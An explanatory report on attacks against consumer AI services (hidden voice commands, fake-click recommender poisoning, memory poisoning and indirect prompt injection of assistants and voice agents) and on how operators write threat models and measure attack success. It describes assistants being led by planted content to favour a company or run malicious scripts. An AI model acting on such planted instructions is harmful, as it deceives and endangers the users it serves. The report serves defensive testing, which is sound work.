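# Manipulating consumer AI services in use: attacks, their costs and profits, and the defences

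## Consumer AI services and how their inputs can be manipulated

A consumer AI service is a product for the general public in which a trained model interprets inputs, ranks items or takes actions. A trained model is software whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters, that a computer has fitted to examples. Consumer AI services include voice assistants, the automated checks that some banks run on callers' voices, the recommender systems behind shopping and music sites, and chat assistants that search the web and advise people what to buy. All of them act partly on material from strangers, since anyone within earshot of a phone can make a sound and anyone with an account can click or post. Someone manipulates such a service by deliberately supplying material that makes its output benefit them and harm the user, the operator or a competitor.

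A voice command is the simplest case. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues played garbled speech from a loudspeaker to two smartphones, a Samsung Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6. The phones often accepted it as a command, sometimes even when most human listeners could not understand it. An attacker who hid such a sound in a popular video could switch strangers' phones to airplane mode or make them open a web page that installs malware. The attacker would benefit and the phones' owners would be harmed, though in this study only researchers played the commands.

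Attacks on ranked lists are more commercial. A seller opens a batch of accounts and uses them to click on, like and save the seller's own product. The site's recommender system, which chooses and orders items for each user largely from records of what users did, counts this activity as demand and shows the product to more people. The seller gains sales, rival sellers slip down the list, and shoppers get worse recommendations. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the research, attributes such promotion mostly to individual vendors. Fake behaviour can also earn money directly. Michael Smith's $8 million in music royalties came from software that played AI-generated songs with no one listening, according to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026).

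Companies can manipulate AI assistants to get themselves recommended. For example, a reader clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's blog, which opens the reader's assistant with a prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. When the reader asks the same assistant weeks later which supplier to choose, it may recommend that company. The company could then win a customer from a better supplier, without the reader knowing why the assistant recommended it. Microsoft (2026) found 31 companies planting such requests, but it counted attempts, not successes.

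### From input to output

Older voice assistants turn sound into text and then text into an action. Carlini and colleagues divide the conversion to text into four steps. Pre-processing removes frequencies outside the range of the human voice and near-silent stretches. Feature extraction cuts the remaining sound into frames of about 20 milliseconds and records the dominant frequencies in each. A model then matches those features to likely words, and post-processing ranks the candidate sentences using grammar. The top-ranked sentence goes to ordinary software that dials, searches or changes a setting.

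The first filter is crude, so noise that is not speech gets through if it is loud enough and in the right frequency range. The features keep only some of the information that people use to understand speech, so a sound can be unintelligible to a listener and still match a command.

A voice agent is a voice service that uses a language model and can also operate tools such as email. It may process sound directly, without first converting it to text. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, describe the designs now in use. Some cut sound into audio tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that the model handles in the same sequence as pieces of written text. Others convert sound into continuous features that share a numerical space with the text, and a hybrid design does both. The model then produces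 a spoken or written reply, or a tool call, which is a structured line that makes another program send a message or fetch a file.

An outsider can reach these chains through the microphone, a recording that the user uploads, another person's voice on a shared call, or a clip that an agent fetches from the web by itself. The outsider normally can't reach the user's own instruction, the running model or the list of tools. A telephone voice check begins with similar sound processing and ends in a yes-or-no decision about who is speaking, and an outsider can reach it by phoning.

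A recommender system learns from a log of which items each user clicked, liked or saved, often together with the text and images that describe each item. Wang and colleagues describe a general form in which training fits a short list of numbers to every user and every item, so that the lists together predict the behaviour in the log. To serve a user, the system combines that user's numbers with those of each candidate item to score the user's likely interest, then sorts the items by score. People click mostly on items they see, and those clicks enter the log, so a small early boost to an item can reinforce itself.

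Anyone with an account can write to that log, and on many sites sellers write their own item descriptions. People outside the company ordinarily cannot edit the scores or change another user's record. Some designs run part of the training on users' devices, so an attacker's device can also send manipulated updates to the model.

An assistant that gives advice draws on more sources. It turns the question into a search, fetches web pages, and combines their text with the question and whatever it has stored about the user. The stored information can include preferences, details of past projects, and standing instructions, such as to use formal language. The language model receives all this as one long text and continues it with an answer. Outsiders write the web pages, and often the documents and emails that a user wants summarised.

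Microsoft lists several ways for someone other than the user to add to an assistant's stored memory. A link can open the assistant with a request already typed, a document can contain hidden instructions, and a stranger can persuade the user to paste in text. Security researchers call it memory poisoning when the assistant stores a planted statement that affects later conversations.

### Describing an attack

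An attacker can manipulate a single input just before the model processes it, or manipulate the data from which the model learns. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the first evasion and the second poisoning. The difference matters because the effects of poisoning can last longer. A garbled command works once, on the phones in the room, but fake clicks stay in the log until somebody removes them, and they can change the list of every user whose scores depend on them.

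An attacker with an ordinary account can contribute to a recommender system's training data without insider access, because the operator trains the system on the public's behaviour. Memory poisoning fits neither of NIST's two terms well, because the planted statement doesn't change the model's parameters but persists after the conversation in which it arrived.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's internal parameters and can compute a gradient, which shows how to adjust each part of an input to move the output towards the target. With black-box access, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs and has to work by trial and error. Carlini and colleagues made their garbled commands for the phones this way. They distorted a spoken command, played it to the recogniser, made it clearer if the recogniser failed,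 and distorted it more if a person could still understand it. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical kind and treats white-box analysis mainly as a worst-case test.

In a transfer attack, an attacker who can't see the target model's parameters prepares the input on another model whose parameters they can see, then uses it against the target. This often works because different models have similar boundaries between their categories, but it may fail for a particular pair of models.

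The same idea serves against recommender systems. Write *D* for the genuine records and *M* for the fake ones. Wang and colleagues set out the attacker's task as one optimisation inside another, here in simplified notation:

$$\max_{M} A(\Theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} L(\Theta;\, D \cup M)$$

The inner part is ordinary training, which finds the parameters Θ* that minimise the prediction error *L* on genuine and fake records together. The outer part alters the fake records to raise *A*, the attacker's measure of success, such as the target item's rank in users' lists. An outsider cannot retrain the real recommender to test a set of fake records, so the calculation usually runs on a surrogate, the attacker's own imitation of the system. How well the resulting records work on the real system depends on how closely the surrogate matches it.

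Services that use language models are vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which a third party places instructions in content that the assistant reads or hears on a user's behalf, and the model acts on them as if they came from the user. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user tries to get around the model's restrictions. Chen and colleagues attribute the weakness to a blurred boundary between instructions and data. The boundary is especially blurred in audio, where one recording may hold both the user's spoken request and the material the request is about.

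Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches a stated goal. It is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as an attempt and what the goal was. In the phone experiment, the phone accepted the garbled "OK Google" in 38 of 40 trials and the garbled command to call 911 in 16 of 40. Carlini and colleagues also paid online workers to transcribe the same sounds. The workers understood "OK Google" in 86 of 376 attempts and the 911 command in 246 of 260. If the goal is a command that the phone accepts and the owner does not understand, and the two outcomes are independent, the success rates are about 73% for "OK Google" and 2% for the 911 command. They are 95% and 40% if the phone only has to accept the command. The true rates for the stricter goal are probably somewhat higher, since the workers could replay the sound and earned a bonus for getting it right.

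Even those figures measure success only up to the point where the phone has interpreted the command. End-to-end success covers every step from delivering the input to the final effect on the live service.

### The laboratory and the live service

Most published attack success rates come from tests in which the model does not change, the researcher can query it freely and give it clean inputs, and nobody tries to stop the attack. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes the usual measure as the share of deliberately altered test items that a model still classifies correctly, and says it is unclear how this applies to real deployments. A live service meets none of the four test conditions, though some matter more than others.

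Operators change their models, sometimes for reasons unrelated to security, so an attack that works now may fail a few months later. Microsoft reports that in multiple cases, behaviours previously reported in its Copilot assistant could no longer be reproduced. It adds that the effect of planted memories differs between assistants and has changed over time. A reported success rate therefore needs a date and a product version.

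Price is a small part of what limits an attacker's queries. *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (He, Meng and colleagues, 2019) lists Amazon's image recognition at $1,300 per million queries. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need under 1,000 queries, which would cost less than $1.30 at the old Amazon price. The larger obstacle is that a thousand near-identical requests look odd, and an operator can cap the rate or close the account. He and colleagues therefore treat a low query count as a way to escape detection. A consumer product also tends to return only its final output, without the confidence scores that make the search quicker. Someone probing a recommender system may also have to wait until the operator retrains it before learning anything.

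Delivering an attack can also be difficult, especially with sound. In the phone experiment, recognition failed when the loudspeaker was more than 3.5 metres away or when background noise was nearly as loud as the command. With moderate noise, the phones understood 85% of normal commands and 60% of garbled ones. Many tests avoid this problem by sending audio files directly to the model. Chen and colleagues did this with AudioHijack, their attack on voice agents, and also chose clips that had already worked on a local model.

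A laboratory copy of a recommender system accepts whatever records the researcher adds, but a live one may ask for a payment card or phone number before opening an account, and a fraud team may delete the account a week later. WFAE notes that a spike in plays of a single song can set off streaming services' fraud detectors. Wang and colleagues name cost and invisibility, along with knowledge, as the limits on a real attacker. Staying invisible raises the cost, because fake accounts that behave like people take more work.

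Laboratory figures often overstate the danger of a given technique, but live attackers also have options that laboratory tests exclude. Researchers commonly require an altered input to look or sound unchanged to a person, while someone attacking an unattended system can ignore that rule. Attackers can also use cruder methods. NIST recounts a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake sites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the investigators found 100 adversarial ones, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimisation. Apruzzese and colleagues put the general point as "Real attackers don't compute gradients", a phrase that *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) repeats.

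That evidence is incomplete, because investigators can only count the attacks they notice, and a well-optimised one would be harder to notice. It is still a reason not to judge a service's exposure only by its resistance to the most refined technique in the literature. Crude attacks can also matter when there are enough of them. NIST also reports that ID.me, a face recognition service that US states used to check benefit claimants, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, some with masks and some with pictures of other people.

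### Does it pay?

A researcher asks whether an attack can work, but someone who makes a living from attacks asks whether it is profitable. Expected profit is the average revenue from an attack minus its fixed costs, its running costs and the average loss from getting caught. The success rate alone doesn't determine this, as two hypothetical attacks show. The first works only once in a thousand tries, but each try costs one cent, so a success costs about $10 and brings in $50. The second works nine times in ten and brings in $100 per success, but it costs $10,000 to prepare. It loses money until about the 112th attempt, and the operator may well have fixed the vulnerability by then.

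To assess a particular service, an operator first defines what a realistic attacker knows, can reach and can afford. The operator then measures how well attacks succeed on the service as it actually runs. The evidence differs by type of attack, so hidden commands to voice assistants, imitated voices on the telephone, fake accounts in recommender systems and text planted in assistants' sources each need separate examination. The operator can use the success rates to estimate what an attack costs, then compare that cost with the likely revenue and the risk of getting caught. The operator chooses defences last, because a defence is worth its cost only if it reduces the attacker's profit enough.

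## Describing a realistic attacker

A threat model is a written description of who might attack a service, what they want and what they can do. An operator needs one before testing, because the success rate of an attacker with a thousand accounts is of little use in predicting that of an attacker with ten. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of the security of AI systems that predict their surroundings, holds that a claim about an attack is meaningful only under an explicit threat model.

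Suppose the operator of a shopping site is worried about attacks on its recommender system. A testable statement of the threat, with invented figures, might be: "A seller with 200 accounts, $2,000 and four weeks can get a new kettle into the first ten items shown beside the site's best-selling kettle, for at least 5% of the shoppers who open that page, and keep it there for seven days." The operator's staff could test this by attempting the attack, and they might fail. The statement "malicious sellers could poison our recommendations" is too vague to test and is probably true of every shopping site.

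### Writing the threat model

The operator should first state the attacker's goal as an effect in the world. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, point out that real attackers have broader aims than getting past a model. The kettle seller, for example, wants sales, so a high rank that doesn't bring any is a failure.

The operator then asks who benefits, which may not be obvious. A burst of fake clicks on a kettle usually helps its seller, but a rival could buy them to get the seller banned. A site that automatically punishes whoever seems to benefit therefore gives attackers a second way to manipulate it.

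The threat model should also list which inputs the attacker can and can't reach. The kettle seller can write a product description and run accounts, but can't edit another shopper's history.

The terms "white-box" and "black-box" are too vague on their own to describe what an attacker knows. Apruzzese and colleagues quote one paper whose black-box attacker has no knowledge of the target model and no similar data, and another whose black-box attacker has ready-made local models for the same task. It is safer to state the specific facts, such as whether the attacker owns an identical speaker to practise on or knows that the site retrains its recommender every night. *Towards Safe World Models* also recommends reporting the model version and the settings of any defence.

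The number of attempts an attacker gets means little unless the operator also states what the attacker learns from each one. An attacker who sees the result of each of 50 attempts may be stronger than one who makes 1,000 and learns nothing. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's four-layer spam detector. Its first layers block high-volume attacks, including those that send many queries to learn how the detector reacts. The final decision draws on several layers and isn't immediate, so a spammer may not know which message failed or why.

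Attackers spend working time as well as money. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Counting only queries would make the winner's attack look easier, even though it may have taken far more work.

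Finally, the operator writes down how soon somebody would notice the attack and what would happen then. Facebook (2012) found that spam attacks usually started on Friday night, when staff were less likely to be at work. Facebook (2015) explained that faster detection matters because it lowers the profit, and attackers abandon unprofitable campaigns.

Published checklists can help with all this, but they leave gaps. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied three threat-modelling methods to one company's system, which uses language models to read customers' emails and write market reports. It compared the results with a list of ten risks for language-model software kept by OWASP, a security foundation. Nine of the risks applied to the system, and the three methods together missed five of them. One of the missed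 risks was excessive agency, which means letting a model act with too little human checking. This is an obvious concern for a voice agent that can send email.

Seven of the company's developers rated the methods. All three scored worst on threats that involve people's behaviour, but the two that explicitly cover possible attackers scored slightly better. The developers had only read a report on the results, so this is weak evidence for naming attackers, but naming them takes very little effort.

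### Attackers seen in practice

Public knowledge of real attackers is patchy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that organisations learn about attack patterns in isolation and share them "inconsistently, if at all". The best-documented attackers are those who left financial evidence or caused public embarrassment.

Sellers and marketers want customers, so their budget depends on what a customer is worth. A seller who makes $8 on each kettle and expects an attack to bring 500 extra sales would lose money by spending more than $4,000 on it. Sellers also risk having the site close their shop.

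A royalty fraudster who copies Michael Smith's scheme needs a great many plays, spread over enough songs that none shows a suspicious spike, but doesn't need to persuade anyone. The fraudster's budget can grow with the income, but the evidence grows too, and the penalty may be prison.

Account thieves can accept a very low success rate, because the money from one bank account may cover the cost of thousands of failed calls. Some work in organised groups. Guardio, a security company, found that phishing emails had compromised about 30,000 Facebook accounts. It traced the emails to several actors linked to Vietnam, who had their own outlets for turning stolen accounts into money. Guardio has a commercial interest in such threats, so its findings need independent confirmation.

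A political operator wants many people to see a claim, or not to see one, before a particular date. The operator's budget isn't limited by sales. Losing every fake account the day after an election may not matter if the operator has no further use for them.

Pranksters want a visible failure, so they gain from being noticed. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, and users needed only some spare time to teach it to post racist messages. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the harmful posts began within 24 hours of Tay's launch.

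An abusive partner in the same home may share the victim's account and know their PIN. They don't need a hidden command, because they can speak to the assistant or read its history. They want to control one person, so a defence that looks for an unusually high number of requests won't catch them.

Organised fans are harder to classify. Thousands of people may agree to play a new song all day so that it climbs a chart. Each account belongs to a real person, nobody pays the fans, and closing their accounts would punish some of the service's most enthusiastic customers.

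### Where promotion becomes attack

Whether those fans are attacking anything depends on what a play is supposed to mean. They are using the service normally if a play only means that a track played on a customer's device, but they are giving the recommender false information if it treats a play as a sign that someone wanted to listen. If the service uses a pro-rata pool, which divides all subscription money according to each track's share of total plays, their extra plays for one artist also reduce what other artists receive.

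Sellers have similar grey areas. A site may let sellers buy adverts but not clicks. A seller might instead send past customers a discount code and ask them to save a new product. The customers are real, but the seller has partly bought their interest. A company with a "Summarize with AI" button on its blog could argue that readers choose to click it, but they are choosing to get a summary, and probably not to have their assistant remember the company as a trusted source.

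An operator can write a threat model without settling the ethics, but it needs a written rule for what counts as an attack. It could ask whether each action reflects a real person's own interest, and whether users would object if they knew why their results had changed. Without such a rule, one tester will count a discount code as a successful attack and another will count it as marketing, so their success rates won't be comparable.

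### What researchers usually assume

Academic papers tend to describe a different attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, which uses models with many layers of parameters. Only three of the 88 gave any cost in money, and none measured human effort.

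For comparison, the same researchers examined a month of data from a commercial phishing detector, the source of the cropped and blurred images described earlier. According to their slides, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 samples in July 2022, while NIST gives the number as 4,600. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients. They acknowledge that some attackers may use them without anyone having proved it.

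Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, similarly reports in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based methods, and sometimes better.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed people who build AI systems about who could reach their data, models and outputs. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners answered at least part of the questionnaire. Only 4.1% of participants reported a system that gave outsiders the access needed for white-box evasion, compared with 34.6% for black-box evasion.

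The number of queries that papers assumed also differed from the limits that participants reported:

| Queries | Black-box evasion papers that needed this many | Participants whose system allowed this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | – | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | 15.6% |

The mismatch is smaller than it looks, since an attack that needs 500 queries also works where queries are unlimited. About 24% of participants allowed more than 1,000 queries. But Grosse and colleagues warn that an operator can easily add a limit, so an attack that depends on unlimited queries may not stay practical.

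Research on poisoning made even more generous assumptions about attackers' access. Of 16 papers, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data and the other three altered more, whereas 71.6% of participants said that outsiders couldn't reach their training data. Consumer recommender systems are more open to outsiders, but 10% is still a lot. If a site logs 50 million actions a month, a tenth of them is 5 million, so an attacker with 200 fake accounts would need 25,000 actions from each.

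But the kettle seller doesn't need to supply a tenth of the whole log. If only 40 real shoppers have looked at the new kettle, 200 fake ones will make up most of its record. A threat model for a recommender should therefore include the share of the target item's data that the attacker can supply, as well as their share of the whole log.

The survey records practitioners' own accounts of their systems, not how often attacks succeed. Many of the participants worked in healthcare, cybersecurity or the car industry. Newer surveys are much smaller. Kakkad and colleagues questioned 12 professionals, some of whom they recruited at a conference in 2023. Those with a background in security tended to be more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning showed no clear link to concern, but the sample is too small for these findings to be more than a hint. *Expanding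 ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) summarises older studies in which practitioners worried most about poisoning and theft of their models, while most research on attacks concerned evasion.

### The case for assuming the worst

Some researchers deliberately make generous assumptions about what an attacker can do, because a defence also has to withstand attacks that nobody has developed yet. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a major machine learning conference and got around seven of them. Those seven had stopped the gradient-based attacks usually used for testing without making the models much harder to fool. An adaptive attacker, who knows of a defence and changes the attack in response, might have found the same weaknesses later.

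Testers can also use gradients to save time. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that an attacker without gradients would run much the same search, but would pick changes at random and keep the best. If so, a white-box test quickly finds the changes that a patient attacker would eventually find without gradients.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, make white-box methods more realistic. An attacker can use one to prepare a transfer attack on a commercial service that runs the same model or a similar one, much as Chen and colleagues first tried their AudioHijack clips on a local model. Grosse and colleagues may have missed this route because they asked whether outsiders could see the participant's own model. Of their participants, 48.1% took models from third parties and trained them further. If the original model is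 public, an attacker can study a model similar to the target even if the operator keeps its own version secret.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that permissive assumptions about attackers have nonetheless held back practical defences. They examine a published attack on a hospital system that flags staff who open patient records without good reason. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who is assumed to know the detector's parameters and makes extra requests to disguise the one that matters. With a complete view of the access records, the attack hid the important request 77% of the time and the extra ones 100%. With a partial view, the figures fell to 70% and 25%. Even the partial view covered about 24,700 requests a week, while a doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of 140.

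Preparing for the worst case can also make a service worse for ordinary users. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, consider robust models, which are hard to fool but usually make more ordinary mistakes. Let *A* be the normal model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that come from attackers, and *z* the accuracy that the robust model gives up. If every error costs the same, and every attack on the normal model succeeds, the robust model breaks even when

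$$z = Ap$$

A service with 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs from attackers can give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy for a defence, before counting the extra cost of training. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the service can give up about 8.7 points. An operator therefore needs realistic estimates of how often attackers will try and how much harm they will do, which a worst-case test does not provide.

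For a service already in use, testers should decide what to test first, and how much to spend on it, based on what a realistic attacker could do. White-box tests are still useful for checking that a new defence does more than block the current attack. If the service is built on an open-weight model, the description of a realistic attacker should include access to that model's parameters.

### Two worked examples

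A home speaker might be able to read out messages and calendars and place orders, and ask for a PIN only when an order exceeds $20. At least two very different attackers could plausibly target it.

| | Stranger with a popular video | Abusive partner in the home |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Orders for the stranger's $15 product from 1 in 1,000 homes where the video plays | Learn every day where the victim is going |
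| Who benefits and who loses | The stranger gains sales; owners pay for unwanted goods | The partner gains control; the victim loses privacy and perhaps safety |
| Can reach | Sound from a television or phone near the speaker | The speaker, its app and the shared account |
| Knows | How an identical speaker reacts, but not the model's parameters | The PIN and the household's routine |
| Attempts | One per viewing, after unlimited practice at home | Several a day for months, with an answer each time |
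| Can spend | $1,000 and a month's work | Spare time |
| If noticed | The video site removes the video and the operator cancels the orders | The victim may change the password, or may face retaliation |

A stranger trying to place an order through someone else's smart speaker may need adversarial audio, which is sound altered so that a model interprets it differently from a person, because an owner who heard the command could cancel the order. An abusive partner can just ask the speaker a question. The operator would learn nothing about the partner's chances of success by testing hidden sounds, and a security alert to the account holder might go straight to the abuser.

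For the shopping recommender, the kettle seller's threat model can also list the evidence that would confirm or correct each answer.

| | Kettle seller | Evidence the operator can collect |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A place in the first ten items beside the best-selling kettle, for 5% of its viewers, for seven days | Lists shown to ordinary shoppers before and during a test |
| Who benefits and who loses | The seller gains up to 500 sales; rivals lose places and shoppers get a worse list | Sales of the new kettle and its rivals |
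| Can reach | 200 accounts and the product's own description | Number of accounts used in past cases |
| Knows | Public pages and the seller's own sales figures | What the site displays to sellers |
| Attempts | One four-week campaign, with results visible after each night's retraining | Delay between a click and a change in rank |
| Can spend | $2,000, including paid labour | Current prices of accounts and labour |
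| If noticed | The site deletes the clicks and closes the shop | Days from first fake click to removal in past cases |

The answer to the last question can change the answers to the others. If the fraud team usually removes fake clicks within three days, a seller who needs to stay in the top ten for a week has to add accounts faster than the team closes them, and $2,000 may no longer be enough.

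## Measuring attack success on a service in use

An operator who has written a threat model can test it by carrying out the attack, or a harmless version of it, on the live service. The kettle seller's threat model contains most of the plan for this test, including the budget and the target rank. The result should be a number that others can check.

### Running the test

Before seeing any results, the tester sets the goal and decides what counts as one attempt. For a hidden voice command, an attempt could be playing one recording once. For the kettle seller, it is the whole four-week campaign, because the 200 accounts together produce a single result.

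An attack's success rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured per command, per recording or per play. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) reports an attack on Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa using ten commands, in a quiet office with the loudspeaker about 10 cm from the device. Each command had ten recordings, each played up to three times, and counted as a success if any recording worked. The success rate per command was 100%. On average, 6.6 of a command's ten recordings worked, which is 66% per recording. The rate per play would be about 30% if every play had the same independent chance of working.

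Testers should use accounts, devices and items they own, so that nobody else receives the command or loses a sale. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) did this in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (NATO StratCom COE), a research centre in Riga. In autumn 2025 they registered 28 accounts on seven social media platforms and published 126 posts with no political content. They bought fake likes, comments, views and shares for those posts, then checked four weeks later how much remained. Because they had bought the activity, they knew it was fake, whereas an outside observer could only guess.

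A test also needs an untouched control. If the test kettle climbs 30 places in a month and a similar kettle with no fake clicks climbs 24, cold weather may explain most of the rise. The tester should choose at random which kettle to promote, and the control should compete in a different list, because a rising product pushes down the products it passes. In a voice test, the tester can play the same song without the hidden command to detect accidental activations, and a clearly spoken command to check that the equipment works.

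The control, in which the same requests are sent undisguised, should get as many attempts as the attack. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent Llama 2, an older open-weight model, 160 undisguised requests that it was supposed to refuse, and collected 50 replies to each at a setting that makes replies more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An elaborate attack that succeeds on 83% of requests with 50 tries at each may therefore have added nothing.

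The tester then repeats the test on several days and, where possible, on several versions of the product, noting the date and version each time, because versions sold under the same name can differ. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) made 1,000 attempts to extract a secret from each of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They succeeded in 4.6% of attempts on the older version and 16.1% on the newer one. These models are now old, but the result is a reason not to assume that an update makes a service safer.

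The log should include every failure, with the step at which it happened, as well as any attempts that the tester abandoned. Someone also has to decide which attempts succeeded, and an automated checker makes mistakes. Let *a* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the checker recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that the tester should expect to measure as

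$$ta + f(1-a)$$

If the true success rate is 2%, and the checker recognises 90% of successes but also counts 5% of failures as successes, the measured rate will average 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. On a live service, the tester can often check the effect directly, for example by checking whether the email arrived.

An outside tester should tell the operator the results before publishing them. NATO StratCom COE discussed preliminary results with the platforms before publishing *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2024). But the operator may not fix the problem. In the first round of these tests, NATO StratCom COE reported a sample of fake accounts, and more than 95% were still active three weeks later.

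After a fix, the tester runs the attack again, including on items not reported to the operator. In the 2025 round, TikTok removed fake activity from the posts the researchers had reported, but similar activity survived on posts they hadn't mentioned. Retesting only the reported posts would have suggested that TikTok had solved the problem.

The tester should also try to get around the fix. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested an assistant built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, in a simulated office. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this model, and the best one worked 81% of the time on tasks they had held back.

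### From delivery to effect

An attack usually has to get through several steps, and the end-to-end rate is the product of the rates at each. Here is an invented case of a hidden command to a home speaker:

| Step | Share of attempts that pass, among those that reached this step | Left from 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The sound reaches the speaker | 80% | 800 |
| The speaker understands it as intended | 50% | 400 |
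| The speaker acts on it | 30% | 120 |
| The owner doesn't notice | 50% | 60 |

The end-to-end rate is 6%. A tester who sent audio files straight to the speech model and stopped there would have reported 50%.

Each share is conditional on the steps before it. Write *D* for delivered, *U* for understood, *A* for acted on and *N* for not noticed, with a vertical bar meaning "given that":

$$P(\text{success}) = P(D) \times P(U \mid D) \times P(A \mid D, U) \times P(N \mid D, U, A)$$

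Taking the shares from separate experiments can make the result wrong. Suppose that owners fail to notice 80% of all the hidden sounds the tester plays. The sounds that the speaker recognises best are probably also the clearest to people, and a speaker that starts placing an order attracts attention. Owners may therefore miss only 50% of the commands that the speaker carries out. Using 80% in the last step would give 9.6% instead of 6%. The earlier estimate of 73% for the garbled "OK Google" has this weakness, because the phones and the human listeners were tested separately.

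Some published papers on attacks leave out the early steps. Eykholt and colleagues complain that researchers go straight to attacking the model without considering how the attacker would learn about it and gain access. Leaving a step out of the calculation is equivalent to assuming that it always succeeds.

### Small samples and repeated attempts

Testing the whole chain on a live service is slow, so testers often make only a few attempts. If 20 independent attempts all fail, the tester might conclude that the attack doesn't work. But an attack with a true success rate *p* fails 20 times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

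$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

If all 20 attempts fail, the tester can say with one-sided 95% confidence only that the true success rate is no higher than about 14%. This limit falls to 3% after about 100 failures in a row, and to 1% after about 300. The hidden command above, which succeeds 6% of the time, would fail all 20 attempts in 29% of such tests.

The attempts also have to be independent. Twenty plays of one recording, on one speaker in one afternoon, could all fail because of the same noisy fridge. The problem is worse for the kettle seller, whose campaign counts as one attempt however many clicks it contains, so an operator who wants 20 attempts needs 20 products to promote.

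The success rate per attempt is useful for working out what a success costs, and the rate per campaign for working out how likely an attacker is to succeed eventually. At 6% per attempt, 50 independent attempts on the same home would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. But the owner notices half of the commands that the speaker carries out. If the first discovery ends the campaign and nobody notices the failed commands, the attacker is as likely to be discovered first as to succeed first, so the rate per campaign is only about 50%.

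Researchers sometimes compare a success rate over many tries with a success rate for a single try without realising it. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The first method had 392 tries at each goal, and the second had one. If each try has a 1% chance of working, 392 independent tries produce at least one success 98% of the time.

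Testers can't safely calculate the success rate of a campaign of repeated attempts from the average success rate of single attempts. CAISI tried to make its assistant carry out five harmful tasks, such as running a malicious script, and single attempts succeeded 57% of the time on average. When it made 25 attempts at each task, the average chance of succeeding at least once was 80%. If every attempt had a 57% chance, 25 attempts would almost certainly have been enough to succeed at all five tasks. Some tasks must have been much harder than others, so testers should report the rate for each task separately.

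### Common errors

Testing only in a laboratory is common even in good research. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) looked for ten errors in 30 papers from the previous decade at four leading security conferences. Two reviewers read each paper independently, then discussed it with a third, and gave the paper the benefit of the doubt if they were uncertain. Every paper had at least three of the errors, and more than half relied at least partly on laboratory tests without properly discussing the practical limits. The reviewers also contacted 135 of the papers' authors. Of the 49 who replied, 92% agreed that laboratory-only testing was frequent in the field.

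Most of the 30 papers were about using machine learning for security, for example to detect malware, so the counts don't carry over directly to attacks on consumer services. But one of Arp and colleagues' experiments shows how laboratory results can mislead. They compared an elaborate detector of network attacks with a simple rule that counted data packets in ten-second windows. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless packets, the detector caught 88.2% of the malicious packets and the simple rule caught 99.6%. The attack in the laboratory recording was so obvious that almost any method would have found it.

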